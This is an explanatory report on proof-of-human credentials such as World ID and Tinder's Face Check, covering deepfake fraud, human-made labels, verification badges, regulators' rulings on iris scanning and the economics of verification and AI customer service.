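The council is in a more difficult position. If 400 residents tell their assistants how to vote, the result is as good as if they had voted themselves. If they let the assistants decide, the council has counted 400 residents but may have recorded only the output of one company's software. If the café owner has paid for 200 of the votes, the council can't tell those votes from the others. It could require people to vote in person behind a screen, so that a buyer couldn't check how the people he paid had voted.

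## Proving that a human is present and checking whether trust rises

The council can require its voters to come to the town hall because they live nearby. A man who gets a video call from his daughter's account asking for money has no way to meet her in person before he decides. A personhood credential on her phone would not help him much, since a thief with the unlocked phone could use it too. A credential also can't show that its holder wrote a text, so the wedding poet could hold one and still present a machine's verses.

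### Matching three pictures of one face

World's Deep Face tries to verify that the person on a call is really there. Zoom (2026) announced in April that it would add the check to its video meetings, and its business customers got it in October. World advertises the check by citing Arup, an engineering firm. In 2024, an Arup employee transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person.

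Suppose a finance director joins a call to approve a payment. The system runs a "3-way match", a term from a sales deck described in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026). It checks that three pictures show the same face, and each picture blocks a different trick.

| Picture | Where it comes from | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment image | The Orb took and signed it, and Priya's phone stores it | Somebody who never enrolled could match a selfie to his own video |
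| Fresh selfie | Priya takes it in World's app | A deepfake made from photographs of Priya could match her enrolment image while she is asleep |
| Live video frame | Zoom's video feed | A swindler with his own World ID could pass the selfie check, then appear on the call with Priya's face |

The selfie has to come from a live person. Ping Identity, which sells a similar check, lists printed photographs, screens, replayed videos and masks as the usual ways to cheat. An attacker can also bypass the camera by feeding generated video straight into the phone's software, so the selfie check has to detect that too.

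If the pictures match, everyone on the call sees a badge on Priya's video, but the badge does not name her. A scammer who used his own World ID and face would pass all three comparisons even if he falsely claimed to be the new auditor. Deep Face therefore works best among colleagues, who can recognise Priya and need to know only that the face is real. A firm interviewing a stranger would also have to check an identity document.

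Torpey also reports that one check keeps the badge on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and that an employer can extend this to 30 days, so somebody who took over the account in that time might inherit the badge. Zoom lets hosts require a check in the waiting room and request another during the call, and a firm should request that second check just before any money moves. Even then, the system compares only faces, so Priya or a job candidate could pass the check while reading out a chatbot's answers.

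Most other tools look for traces of manipulation in the video, and those traces may disappear as deepfakes improve. Matching depends less on them, although the selfie check still has to tell a live face from a fake. The main disadvantage of matching is that everyone has to enrol first. A participant without a badge may be a deepfake, or may be a real customer who hasn't enrolled because the nearest Orb is 500 kilometres away.

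The father has the same difficulty. In an early pilot of Deep Face, according to Biometric Update, anyone with World's app could request a check, but only people whom an Orb had scanned could answer. If his daughter has never visited one, he learns nothing from her failure to answer. He would do better to hang up and call the number he has always used for her.

It is too early to say whether Deep Face prevents fraud, and its first users are not neutral judges. Torpey notes that two early partners, the investment firm Pantera and the crypto arm of Bain Capital, have bought World's cryptocurrency, so they profit if World grows.

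### Signatures, dates and concert tickets

Axios reports that DocuSign, the electronic signature company, is testing World ID to confirm that a human, rather than a bot or a hijacked account, signed a document. A landlord using this check for a lease would also need the tenant's name, and would still not know whether the tenant had read the lease.

World's Concert Kit lets artists set tickets aside for verified humans, so that one buyer cannot take 500 seats. According to Biometric Update, the band Thirty Seconds to Mars will use it on a tour in 2027, so there are no results yet. Touts may still find it worth renting verified people's credentials.

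Dating apps need several kinds of proof at once. Tinder offers a Humanness Badge to people who have had an Orb scan. Tinder's *World ID for age verification* describes the badge alongside free Boosts, which temporarily show a profile to more people. Tinder's own Face Check is separate and much more widely used. A new member records a short video selfie, and software checks that a live person made it, that the face matches the profile photos and that the same face is not on other accounts. This stops someone from using a model's photographs, but it does not show who is sending messages from the account weeks later.

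### Labels for human-made work

Most books aren't filmed as they are written, so a "human-made" label on the cover has to rest on other evidence. In March 2026, BBC News' *Is this product 'human-made'?* counted at least eight organisations trying to make such a label as familiar as the Fair Trade logo. Daily AI News' *Really, you made this without AI?* counts at least 12 for text, art, video and music. One of them, Made by Human, lets anyone download its badge and put it on anything.

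The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its Human Authored mark in January 2025, at first only for members' single-author books (Publishers Weekly, 2025). The mark is now open to anyone who has written a book published in the United States, under rules set out in the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*. Non-members pay $10 per title and prove their identity to an outside company. Every author then signs an agreement that the text contains no more than a very small amount of AI writing, and receives a number that readers can look up.

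The rules have to set a limit somewhere, and some of the results are odd. Authors may use a spelling checker but not software that rewrites whole sentences. They may let AI produce the title and the index, but they may use it for brainstorming only "at a very high level". Developing characters with AI goes against the spirit of the mark, even if the author types every word herself. Readers who see the logo are unlikely to know these rules, and another label may have different ones.

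The Guild does not test the books, because it knows of no reliable test. It relies on the author's word and the threat of a lawsuit, and points out that publishers do the same when an author promises that a book is original. The threat is real, but it depends on somebody noticing a false claim. Suppose an author expects the mark to bring in $2,000 of extra sales and would lose $40,000 if caught. Lying pays on average if the chance of being caught is below 5%. The identity check helps because a cheat cannot simply return under another pen name. The Guild also limits how many titles one person can register in a year.

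Some schemes charge for an audit by analysts who use AI detectors, according to Digital Watch's *Human made labels emerge as industries react to AI expansion*. Because detectors make mistakes, such an audit can wrongly find that an honest writer used AI. An auditor could also ask for drafts, sketches or a recording of the work in progress. This makes cheating more work, but a program can also write drafts, and a painter can copy a generated picture by hand.

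Music has the same gap. Interspace Music's *Human-First Label Gains Ground, But Lacks Verifiable Standard* argues that nobody can verify human authorship by inspecting a file, and proposes enforcing a standard when musicians upload their songs. Deezer has succeeded in labelling AI tracks, but it looks for fully generated recordings, which don't include a human band playing a melody that a machine composed.

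A couple who want a wedding poem can check that a human is writing it more easily than a publisher can check a novel, because they can ask the poet to write a few lines while they watch. Nobody can watch a novelist for two years, so most labels on books will continue to depend on a promise that a human wrote them.

### Why honest sellers leave

Customers who can't tell good products from bad ones will pay only an average price, which drives away sellers of good ones. Economists call this adverse selection. George Akerlof described it in 1970 using the example of used cars, whose sellers know much more about them than buyers do.

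The same could happen on a website that sells language lessons by text. Suppose it has 100 tutors, of whom 80 are human and 20 are programs posing as humans. A lesson is worth $40 to a learner if the tutor is human and $5 if not. Learners know the proportions but can't tell which tutors are human.

1. An average lesson is worth 0.8 × $40 + 0.2 × $5, or $33, so learners pay no more than that.
2. Half the human tutors need at least $35 a lesson to make a living. These 40 people leave.
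3. Of the 60 tutors left, 20 are programs. An average lesson is now worth about $28.
4. The other 40 humans need $30, so they leave as well. Only the programs remain, at $5 a lesson.

Reviews and trial lessons would slow this down, and it would not happen if learners liked the programs just as much. The experiments on games and stories suggest that a site should check whether learners do before paying for a solution.

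If human tutors could prove they are human for a dollar a lesson, they could charge close to $40 and stay on the site. But the proof works only if it costs programs much more. At the $30 monthly rent from the last section, a program that gives 100 lessons a month would pay 30 cents a lesson for a badge that raises its price from $5 to $40. The site would need a live check at the start of each lesson, or students would soon pay no more for a tutor with a badge than for the average tutor.

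### What happens to people without a badge

A badge also changes how people see everyone who lacks one. Take a forum with 100 accounts, 80 human and 20 automated, where only humans can verify. If a share v of the humans do so, then

bots' share of unverified accounts = 20 ÷ (20 + 80 × (1 − v))

| Humans who verify | Unverified humans | Unverified bots | Bots' share of unverified accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
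| None | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Half | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Three quarters | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Nine in ten | 8 | 20 | 71% |

The eight people in the last row have not changed their behavior, but a stranger now has good reason to guess that any one of them is a bot. Each person who verifies makes those who have not look more suspicious, which gives them another reason to verify. A badge can therefore become practically compulsory even if no rule requires it.

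Anonymous credentials partly address this, but people still have to trust an issuer enough to enrol. Some who don't enrol won't want to make the effort, while others will have strong reasons to avoid a scan or a government register. If the forum hides unverified accounts, it removes 20 bots but also silences these eight people.

Rented credentials make it harder to tell humans from bots among both verified and unverified accounts. Suppose a site has 80 humans and 20 bots, nine in ten of the humans verify, and ten of the bots rent credentials. Bots then make up 56% of the unverified accounts, down from 71% without renting, so a missing badge is slightly weaker evidence against the eight humans who didn't verify. But bots also make up 12% of the verified accounts, so a reader who takes every badge as proof of a human will be wrong about one time in eight.

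The forum can limit the damage by asking for proof only where it matters, such as in a vote, and letting people read and talk without it. It could also show badges only to users who ask to see them. Bots would then be more of a nuisance in ordinary discussions, so whether these changes are worth making depends on how much harm bots do there.

### Badges on real platforms

Tinder has published the most figures. *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025), from Tinder's owner, Match Group, reports that users' exposure to potential bad actors fell by over 60%, and reports of bad actors by over 40%. Bad actors include spammers, scammers and automated profiles. Match Group estimated exposure from a random sample of profile views. Users also found the app more authentic and trustworthy, although the company doesn't say by how much.

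These results came from Face Check together with other safety measures, so they don't show what the face scan did by itself. Match Group attributes later results to Face Check alone, but these measure interactions with bad actors instead. *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* (2026) reports that such interactions fell by more than 50% on Tinder. At Hinge, another Match Group app, they fell by 20–30%, according to the company's *Tinder Registrations Returned to Y/Y Growth in March* (2026). Match Group doesn't explain the difference, but Hinge may have had fewer crude fakes to begin with.

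Falls this large probably reflect a real effect, since a compulsory face scan seriously hinders someone who runs hundreds of fake profiles. It does much less to stop a dangerous man using his own face. The Markup (2025) found internal documents showing that Match Group had resisted rolling out measures across its apps that would make it harder for bad actors to return. Face Check's search for duplicate faces could help if the company uses it to keep out people it has banned.

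A verification badge may not make people more trusting. *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues, 2019) reports two online studies, with 748 and 2,041 participants, in which people saw tweets with and without Twitter's blue tick. The tick had no significant effect on their willingness to share a tweet or act on it when the accounts were unfamiliar. Participants seem to have understood that an author can be real and still be wrong. The studies did not test requests for money from a stranger claiming to be a bank, so the result may not apply to that kind of contact.

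Twitter had given ticks to well-known accounts after checking who ran them, but in November 2022 it began selling them for $8 a month. Within days, somebody bought one for an account posing as the drugmaker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Eli Lilly apologised for the confusion, and Twitter suspended sales for a time. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that more than half of the 299 Americans surveyed misunderstood the criteria for a blue tick. In December 2025 the European Commission fined Twitter, by then called X, €120 million, partly because anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account.

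A badge can even attract the people it is meant to screen out. Benjamin Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified sites without much checking, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without the seal. This is probably because untrustworthy sites gain much more from a seal than well-known shops do and can get one just as easily. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements did better.

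World's iris scan is a far stricter check than the $8 payment for Twitter's blue checkmark. But it only shows that someone is human, and people may read more into it. Matt Moynahan, who heads a security company, calls the Zoom badge "a blue checkmark for your face", Biometric Update reports. His firm competes for the same customers, but Twitter's experience suggests the comparison is fair.

### What to measure

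A platform that introduces verification should start with some randomly chosen cities or teams and compare them with the rest.

**Impersonation losses** are the most obvious measure, but published totals vary widely. The Next Web (2026) puts losses from deepfake fraud at over $200 million in the first quarter of 2025. Ahmed (2026), in *The growing problem of knowing what's real*, counts more than 1,500 incidents in 2026, with direct losses of $1.5 billion. Ahmed runs Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, and the two figures may not cover the same kinds of fraud. His average is about $1 million per incident, so one case like Arup's costs as much as 25 average ones. A single firm may go years without a loss, which would not show whether its badge works, so it should also count attempts and stage fake calls to see whether staff notice a missing badge.

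The **false refusal rate** is the share of humans trying the check whom it turns away. At 1%, a platform with a million human applicants would refuse 10,000 of them. Appeals will reveal only some of these mistakes, since many people give up. A mistake can harm the user, because accounts that fail Face Check may face a review or lose some features, according to GASA's *How Match Group is Strengthening Safety Measures to Protect Users From Scams*. The platform should pay known humans from varied groups, including older people and people with disabilities, to take the check, and should publish the rate for each group.

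**Departures** include everyone who leaves when asked for proof, even if they would have passed. Match Group says Face Check had minimal impact on revenue, but most people on a free dating app pay nothing, so many could leave without affecting revenue. Tinder had 7% fewer monthly users in March 2026 than a year earlier. That was the slowest decline in 31 months, and new registrations had begun to grow again, so a mass exodus seems unlikely. Only a comparison with similar places without Face Check could show how many people it put off.

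**Trust in verified liars** is the easiest to overlook, because a platform can have fewer scammers and more victims. Suppose ten scammers each write to 1,000 people and 2% reply, for a total of 200 replies. Verification removes five scammers, but the other five get badges and their reply rate rises to 5%, for a total of 250. A platform could detect this by hiding badges from a random sample of users and comparing how often each group replies or sends money to accounts that the platform later bans. If users who see badges lose more, the platform should narrow the wording, for example from "Verified Human" to "Face matched at 10:02", to give scammers less to exploit.

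## Counting the privacy costs and meeting data-protection law

A platform could do well on all four measures while a contractor stored copies of its users' passports. Most of the privacy harm falls on the people being checked, and some of it may come years later, so a platform has to count it separately.

### Where the harm arises

| Stage | Harm | What reduces it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
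| Enrolment | People hand over body data they can never change | Enrolling by document, acquaintance or gathering | Encrypting the data afterwards |
| Enrolment | People agree because they need the money | Small rewards or none; a way to leave later | A longer consent form |
| Storage | Thieves copy the records | Deleting pictures; splitting codes among independent parties | Splitting codes among sister companies |
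| Storage | The owner, or whoever buys the company, finds a new use for the records | Keeping nothing worth reusing | A privacy policy that the owner can rewrite |
| Use | Sites follow a person around the web | Blind signatures; a separate nullifier for each site | Leaving out the person's name |
| Use | People censor themselves because they doubt the proof is anonymous | Outside audits; pages that need no proof | A promise of anonymity |
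| Power | An issuer or a state cuts somebody off | Several issuers; appeals | Better cryptography |

The Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA, leads the EU's supervision of World because World's foundation had its only European subsidiary in Munich. In its decision on World, BayLDA (2025) explained why biometric data need special protection. An iris code is permanent, it can pick one person out of billions without a name or a date of birth, and its owner can't lie about it. Lying can be useful, as when a shopper gives a wrong phone number to avoid sales calls, and in some cases people have a legal right to do it. In Germany, for example, a job applicant may lie if an employer asks whether she is pregnant.

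Splitting a code between two companies helps little if one organisation controls both, as was the case at World in 2024. The foundation's contracts set a penalty for recombining the pieces, but BayLDA noted that the foundation could waive the penalty and that both companies had to follow its instructions. Control can also pass to somebody else. Biometric Update reports that in 2026 Tools for Humanity announced layoffs and plans to shrink in most of its markets. A buyer of the company would probably take over its contracts with whoever holds the codes.

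Blind signatures and nullifiers limit tracking, but they don't help someone an issuer wrongly rejects. BayLDA warned that if many services came to require a World ID, one false match could shut a person out of all of them.

### Spain and Bavaria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company handle personal data only on certain legal grounds, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. For biometric data used to identify a specific person, the company also needs explicit consent or another narrow exception.

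Spain's data protection agency, AEPD, acted first. On 6 March 2024 it ordered Tools for Humanity, for up to three months, to stop scanning people and to block the data it already had. People had complained that World gave them too little information, scanned minors and did not let them withdraw consent, according to AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024). The agency used an emergency power that lets a national regulator act without waiting for the lead regulator, in this case BayLDA.

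Tools for Humanity sued, and the foundation's data protection officer, Jannick Preiwisch, accused AEPD of circumventing the EU's procedures (Biometric Update, *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator's ban in court*). Spain's National Court refused to suspend the order, holding that the public interest in protecting personal data outweighed the company's mainly economic interest (Audiencia Nacional, 2024). The court was ruling on an urgent request and did not decide whether the order was lawful. When the three months ended, the company made a binding commitment to stay out of Spain until BayLDA reached a final decision (AEPD, *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain*, 2024).

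BayLDA announced its decision that December, in *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024). It reprimanded the foundation for keeping iris codes as plain text in a central database from July 2023 to May 2024. Its more important finding concerned consent. World had divided its use of each code into two steps:

1. At enrolment, it compared the newcomer's code with everyone else's. It asked for her consent to this.
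2. Afterwards, it kept her code so that it could compare later applicants with her. For this it claimed a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, which needs no consent.

A user could therefore withdraw consent only between ticking the box and finishing the scan, which might be a few minutes or a few days. BayLDA found this misleading because people had never agreed to the permanent step, which was also the riskier one.

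BayLDA ordered the foundation to erase the codes and pieces it collected through its European operation up to 13 December 2024. It also had to obtain explicit consent for storage and let people delete their data, and it had to stop comparing codes until it did both. Ignoring every order would cost €440,000 in penalty payments, a modest sum for a business that investors valued at $2.5 billion, though BayLDA reserved the right to add a fine. The deadlines start only when the decision becomes final, and World announced an appeal. Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, replied in Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator* that the decision concerned old practices. World now splits each code into three pieces instead of two.

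World then tried to return to Spain. In January 2026 it told AEPD it would open a site in Barcelona the next month and reward people with local services or digital subscriptions instead of cryptocurrency. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* describes the formal warning AEPD issued on 13 February. AEPD found that World's risk assessment did not show a need for biometrics, since it had not properly weighed an alternative without them. AEPD also could not find in World's published policies the legal basis for using biometric data or an explanation of how people could exercise their rights.

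World says users have custody of their own data because the pictures stay on their phones. The AEPD doubted that users fully control the data, since they can access it only through the company's app. The warning imposed no fine and did not forbid the opening. In its later plan for 2026, World still gives priority to Germany, along with the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but no longer to Spain.

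### Paying people for their irises

Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD, targeted the payment for iris scans rather than the scanning itself. It opened an inspection in November 2024, when World relaunched there, and on 24 January 2025 it banned the company from offering any compensation for iris data. According to The Record, Brazilian law requires consent to be free, informed and unequivocal. ANPD reasoned that money can distort a person's decision, and that the same payment influences someone more if they are poor or vulnerable. The company answered that it neither collects nor stores personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Brazil bans TFH from offering compensation for biometric data*.

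Tools for Humanity appealed repeatedly over the following months (Digital Policy Alert's timeline in *ANPD bans Tools for Humanity from offering financial incentives*). On 6 August 2025 ANPD's board upheld the ban, citing the payments and the lack of information about how the company used the data (Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order*). World may still scan Brazilians if it doesn't pay them. Global Voices' *'I sold my iris; now what?'* (2025) found that some people who had already been scanned for the money regretted it and had trouble with the app that held their cryptocurrency.

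The High Court of Kenya, in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), ruled on 5 May that World's whole operation in the country had been illegal. The companies had begun scanning people before they registered as handlers of personal data, and without a valid risk assessment. When the data protection commissioner told them in June 2022 to restrict their work until they had a lawful basis, they replied that they would carry on. The court also rejected the consent they had obtained, because they had tied it to cryptocurrency and explained too little, and because in many cases Orb operators had installed the app and accepted the terms on people's behalf.

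The court barred further collection and gave the companies seven days to delete the data under the commissioner's supervision, according to the law firm Michalsons. RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' biometric data after court ruling* reports that the commissioner's office later said World had erased everything from its 2023 enrolment. The Katiba Institute, the constitutional rights group that brought the case with four others, welcomed the deletion. Kenya's constitution lets groups sue in the public interest, so the institute could sue over other people's scans, and the deletion covered people who might never have gone to court.

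Biometric Update also lists Hong Kong, Portugal and South Korea among the places where World has met resistance from regulators, and authorities in the Philippines and Colombia ordered it to stop in October 2025.

Amnesty International Kenya (2025) called the scanning predatory because it targeted vulnerable communities with a promise of financial inclusion. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, argues that paying for data threatens everyone's ability to consent, not only poor people's. One argument for allowing payment is that a ban leaves a poor person with one option fewer. Defenders could also point out that companies pay people to take part in drug trials, but those participants can drop out, and an independent committee has reviewed the risks. World's early users in Kenya had neither protection. Payment would be easier to defend if people could change their minds after being paid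 and have their codes erased.

Pressure to be scanned can come from an employer as well as from an offer of money. Torpey reports that World now offers to put Orbs in its business customers' offices. If a manager expects to see a badge on the next video call, a worker may find the scan harder to refuse than a stranger's offer of tokens. A firm that wants valid consent should let staff verify themselves another way, and should not let managers see which method each person chose.

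### Is a split iris code still personal data?

If World is right that it holds no personal data, data-protection law gives people no say over their codes once the codes leave the Orb. People could not demand erasure, and World would not need consent to keep comparing the codes.

World bases its argument on the GDPR's definition of personal data as data relating to an identifiable person. An iris code has no name attached, and each piece of a split code looks like random numbers. World told BayLDA that its comparison only sorts applicants into new and existing users, without finding out who anyone is.

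BayLDA answered that identifying someone doesn't require a name. It compared the system to cameras that track a thief across a crowded square by his face. The thief has been identified even if nobody knows his name, because the police can now stop him and not the man beside him. Sorting people by eye colour is different, since each eye can be classified without a stored record of anybody. World has to check whether a person has come before, and it grants or refuses a credential accordingly.

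Splitting the code did not change BayLDA's view, for two reasons. The foundation could easily have recombined the pieces, because it instructed both companies that held them and both used Amazon's cloud. It also had no need to recombine them, because the system existed to recognise returning applicants and did so every day from the pieces alone.

World now has three outside parties hold the pieces, which better addresses the concern about recombination. BayLDA had left open whether a holder truly independent of the foundation would make a difference. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data without names are not automatically personal for everyone who holds them. It depends on whether the holder could realistically identify someone. A university holding one piece probably could not identify anyone from it.

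The change does much less to answer the point about purpose, because the three parties together still single out anyone who comes back. World says its new system makes the data anonymous as soon as they leave the Orb. In its 2026 warning, the AEPD did not test that claim, but it provisionally rejected the older argument that checking uniqueness is not identification. BayLDA also put off a detailed technical examination of the split system. An issuer that plans to enrol Europeans should therefore assume that split codes are personal data and design for consent and erasure from the start.

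The harm a leak could do depends partly on whether an ordinary photograph can yield a usable code. World says that only its own high-resolution infrared cameras can produce one. BayLDA believes that a sharp photograph from a social network could be enough, since a thief would need only a close match to the stored code, but it cites no experiment. If BayLDA is right, someone with the whole database could check whether a particular politician had enrolled without meeting her.

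### Can people leave a permanent register?

World told BayLDA, Bavaria's data-protection authority, that its system would fail if people could withdraw their iris codes whenever they liked, though it had let users delete them for five weeks in the spring of 2024. After it began splitting the codes into pieces, World said it had no duty to delete the pieces.

Wang and colleagues point out that a person missing from the database can enrol again. Suppose a forum bans a man for threatening other members. He has his code erased, goes back to an Orb and receives a new credential. His nullifier at the forum is now different, so the forum treats him as a newcomer.

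BayLDA's solution is for the issuer to ask the connected sites whether any of them has blocked him, and to keep his code only if one has. It argued that keeping everyone's code forever places every user under suspicion for what a few have done. BayLDA thought that storing codes for a limited time would be enough to guard against people who might enrol repeatedly to collect cryptocurrency, since a token was worth about $2. That looks optimistic, because small rewards were enough to attract organised operators to Idena.

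Asking the sites whether they have blocked a user would also miss some abuse. A student whom no site had blocked could vote in the town council's poll, have her code erased, enrol again and vote a second time. To prevent this, the council would have to report everyone who had voted. Whoever asked the sites on the student's behalf would learn which ones she used. Her own phone could ask instead, but it would then need to prove that it had not skipped any.

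A delay would solve much of the problem where nullifiers change with every epoch. Say an epoch is a calendar month and the student asks to leave on 10 November. The issuer cancels her credential at once but keeps her code until the 30th, so she cannot enrol again in November. From 1 December every site would have seen her under a new nullifier in any case, so a second enrolment gains her nothing. (She would have to prove which credential was hers.)

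Lasting bans and one-off payments require an issuer to keep codes for longer. A government that pays each resident €200 would have to keep them until the last claim, and should say so before anyone enrols. An issuer that offers to erase codes after a stated period cannot also guarantee that nobody will ever enrol twice.

### What age checks collect

Age verification is the largest current experiment in making people show credentials to websites. Minocha and colleagues, cited by Porcelli, measured it for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They found that in the US states that require age checks, a single provider serves over 60% of the sites that carry them out. The provider often asks for a photograph of the visitor's face, a government identity document and the name of the site she wants to enter. Some of this information may then go to "fourth parties", companies that neither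 she nor the site deals with.

Someone who visits ten of these sites, chosen at random, will encounter the same provider at about six of them. Each site may learn only that she is an adult, but the provider could link her name and face to a list of those sites. A blind signature removes this danger, which the provider's market share makes much worse.

The pictures can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that attackers had broken into a customer-support contractor's system and may have obtained photographs of government identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age. Anonymous proofs would have left far less to steal, but an anonymous scheme also needs an appeals process for people whom its normal check wrongly refuses. Its staff should delete each document as soon as they have decided the case.

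The EU's age-verification system checks a person's identity document once, not at every site. A dedicated provider confirms the person's age and gives their app a batch of attestations, which websites can verify without registering. The specification's preferred method is zero-knowledge proofs, which avoid the batches and the tracing they make possible. In April 2026 the European Commission urged member states to offer the system by the end of the year. The system proves only age, so one adult could use it to open many accounts.

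### Should anyone have to prove they are human?

Some critics would not accept even a well-designed check. Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the American government, objected to World's plans in 2021. He argued that deleting the pictures did not solve the problem if the company kept codes that would match future scans. "The human body is not a ticket-punch," he wrote. His objection applies only to biometrics. The surveillance scholar Chris Gilliard raised a broader objection in 2024, when Adler and colleagues published their proposal for personhood credentials. He said such schemes expect ordinary people to change their behaviour because AI companies have released products that cause trouble, when the companies should be making safer products.

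Critics also fear that many sites would adopt a check that was easy and private. A newspaper would hesitate to demand passports from its readers, but might well ask for an anonymous token that their browsers could supply in a fraction of a second. If most sites did the same, people would need permission from some issuer to read or speak online, even though no site knew their names.

Defenders of personhood credentials answer that the alternative is fuller identification. They predict that sites unable to keep bots out will ask for phone numbers, selfies and identity documents, and will keep what they collect. Age verification offers limited support for this prediction. Many sites that were legally required to check ages turned to a provider that photographs faces and documents, but most websites have no legal duty to establish that their visitors are human, and some might choose to tolerate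 bots or slow them down.

So the defenders' answer is good where an anonymous proof replaces a document check. A dating app that already stores its members' faces and passports would expose them to less risk if it accepted anonymous proofs instead. The answer is weak for a newspaper that collects no personal data from its readers, which should first try limiting how many pages each visitor can load in an hour.

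## Deciding who pays, and how prices change where firms use AI

A newspaper that asks for proof of personhood has to decide who pays to run the checks and to help people who are wrongly refused. European states must offer their identity wallets free, so taxpayers will cover the cost. Authors outside the Authors Guild pay $10 a title for the Guild's mark. World first paid its users and is now trying to charge websites.

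### From paying users to charging websites

When World started handing out tokens for iris scans in 2023, its founders suggested that the IDs could one day help pay everyone a basic income. The tokens attracted millions of users but also led to trouble with regulators.

In June 2026 Tools for Humanity published a new programme, "The Simple Plan", which leaves out the basic income. World ID stays free for its holders, and applications that check it will pay a fee, according to Biometric Update. The company laid off part of its 500-person team at about the same time. It is concentrating on five countries and wants to adapt the Orb so people can use it without staff.

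Until fees cover its costs, World needs other funding. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reports that its foundation raised $52.5 million in July by selling tokens that buyers may not resell for 12 months. Pantera led the purchase, and Bain Capital's crypto arm took part. In October, according to Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, several financial companies adopted World ID, including VanEck and Bain Capital. Because Bain has a stake in the tokens, its decision is weaker evidence of demand than VanEck's.

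A rough calculation shows why World is courting banks. People have used their World IDs about 450 million times so far. At one cent per use, that would have earned $4.5 million, less than a tenth of what the token sale raised. If 500 employees cost $150,000 each, which is only a guess, payroll alone is $75 million a year. Even with 450 million uses every year, World would have to charge about 17 cents per use to cover that. A discussion forum may earn less than 17 cents from a visitor in a month, but the fee would be negligible for a company about to transfer $25 million. If World depends on fees, it will probably serve businesses with money at risk long before it serves forums and town councils.

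### Each side waits for the other

World also has to attract both sites and users. A site gains little from accepting a credential that few of its visitors hold, and people have little reason to visit an Orb if few sites accept the resulting ID. Economists call this a two-sided market, and credit cards are the usual example. Businesses in such markets often subsidise one side and charge the other. World's tokens subsidised users, but people who came for the tokens did not necessarily want to use the ID.

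World currently plans to sign up many people in a few cities before it expands. If it had 500,000 American users spread evenly over the country, they would be about one resident in 680, and a concert hall that reserved seats for them would leave most of those seats empty. If the same users all lived in San Francisco, they would be more than half the city's population. Concentrating users in a few cities helps concert halls and dating apps, whose customers live near one another, but it does much less for a website with readers everywhere.

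Offices are easier still, because an employer that pays for the check can also supply the users. Nusca reports that the financial firms will keep Orbs on their premises to enrol employees who have not yet been scanned. A firm of 300 people can therefore start without waiting for anyone else to join, though its clients and job applicants will still arrive without a World ID.

If World does win both sides, it could raise its fee for sites, because a dating app whose members nearly all use one credential can't easily drop it. Accepting several issuers from the start would protect the app but allow some duplicate accounts.

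### What it costs to answer a customer

For a firm that offers human contact, wages are likely to cost far more than proof. Take a company that answers customers' questions, with figures invented for illustration. A conversation with a human costs it $8 and one with an AI costs $0.50. The AI fails 30% of the time, and the customer then moves on to a human. Each failure also adds $2 of annoyance, which the company counts as a cost because annoyed customers may leave. If everyone has to try the AI first, the average cost per customer is

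0.50 + 0.3 × (8 + 2) = $3.50

If 60% may go straight to a person and do so, the average is

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3.50 = $6.20

The right to skip the AI therefore costs the company $2.70 per customer, so the company has a strong reason to put the AI first even when the AI works badly. On these figures, putting the AI first is cheaper than an all-human service until the AI fails three times out of four.

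The $6.20 average applies if people who skip the AI have the same mix of problems as everyone else. But customers often know when a bot will be useless. Elliott Confidential, a travel newsletter, quotes a retired banker who finds AI fast and accurate for confirming a flight but not for changing a ticket, and who doesn't mind it as long as he can get around it. If only the 30% of customers whom the AI can't help went straight to a person, the average cost would be 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 0.50, or $2.75. That is less than the $3.50 average when everyone has to try the AI first, because nobody spends time with an AI that can't help them. A company might save money with a menu that sends ticket changes to people and confirmations to the bot.

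Many companies instead judge their AI by "containment", the share of customers who never reach a human. Mitchell (2026), in *California Lawmaker Proposes 5-Minute Human Customer Support Rule for Big Businesses*, blames this measure for "doom loops", in which customers repeat the same steps without reaching a person. An AI that solves the problems of 70 customers out of 100 has a containment rate of 70%, but so does one that solves 50 and makes another 20 customers give up.

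### Charging for the human line

The company could let customers skip the AI for a fee. Sending a customer straight to a person costs the company $8, compared with an average of $3.50 when the customer starts with the AI, so a fee of $4.50 would cover the difference. If the fee is higher, the company makes more money when customers skip the AI than when they try it first.

Charging people whom the AI has already failed has a worse effect. Each further failure then costs the company

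annoyance + share of customers who pay × ($8 − fee)

| Human help after the AI fails | Share who take it | What each failure costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 100% | $10.00 |
| $5 | 80% | $4.40 |
| $15 | 50% | It gains $1.50 |
| None | – | $2.00 |

If human help is free, the company saves $10 for every AI failure it prevents, so it has good reason to improve the AI. If it charges $15 for that help, it earns more when the AI fails, so improving the AI would cut its profits. A company that offers no human help has only a weak reason to improve its AI.

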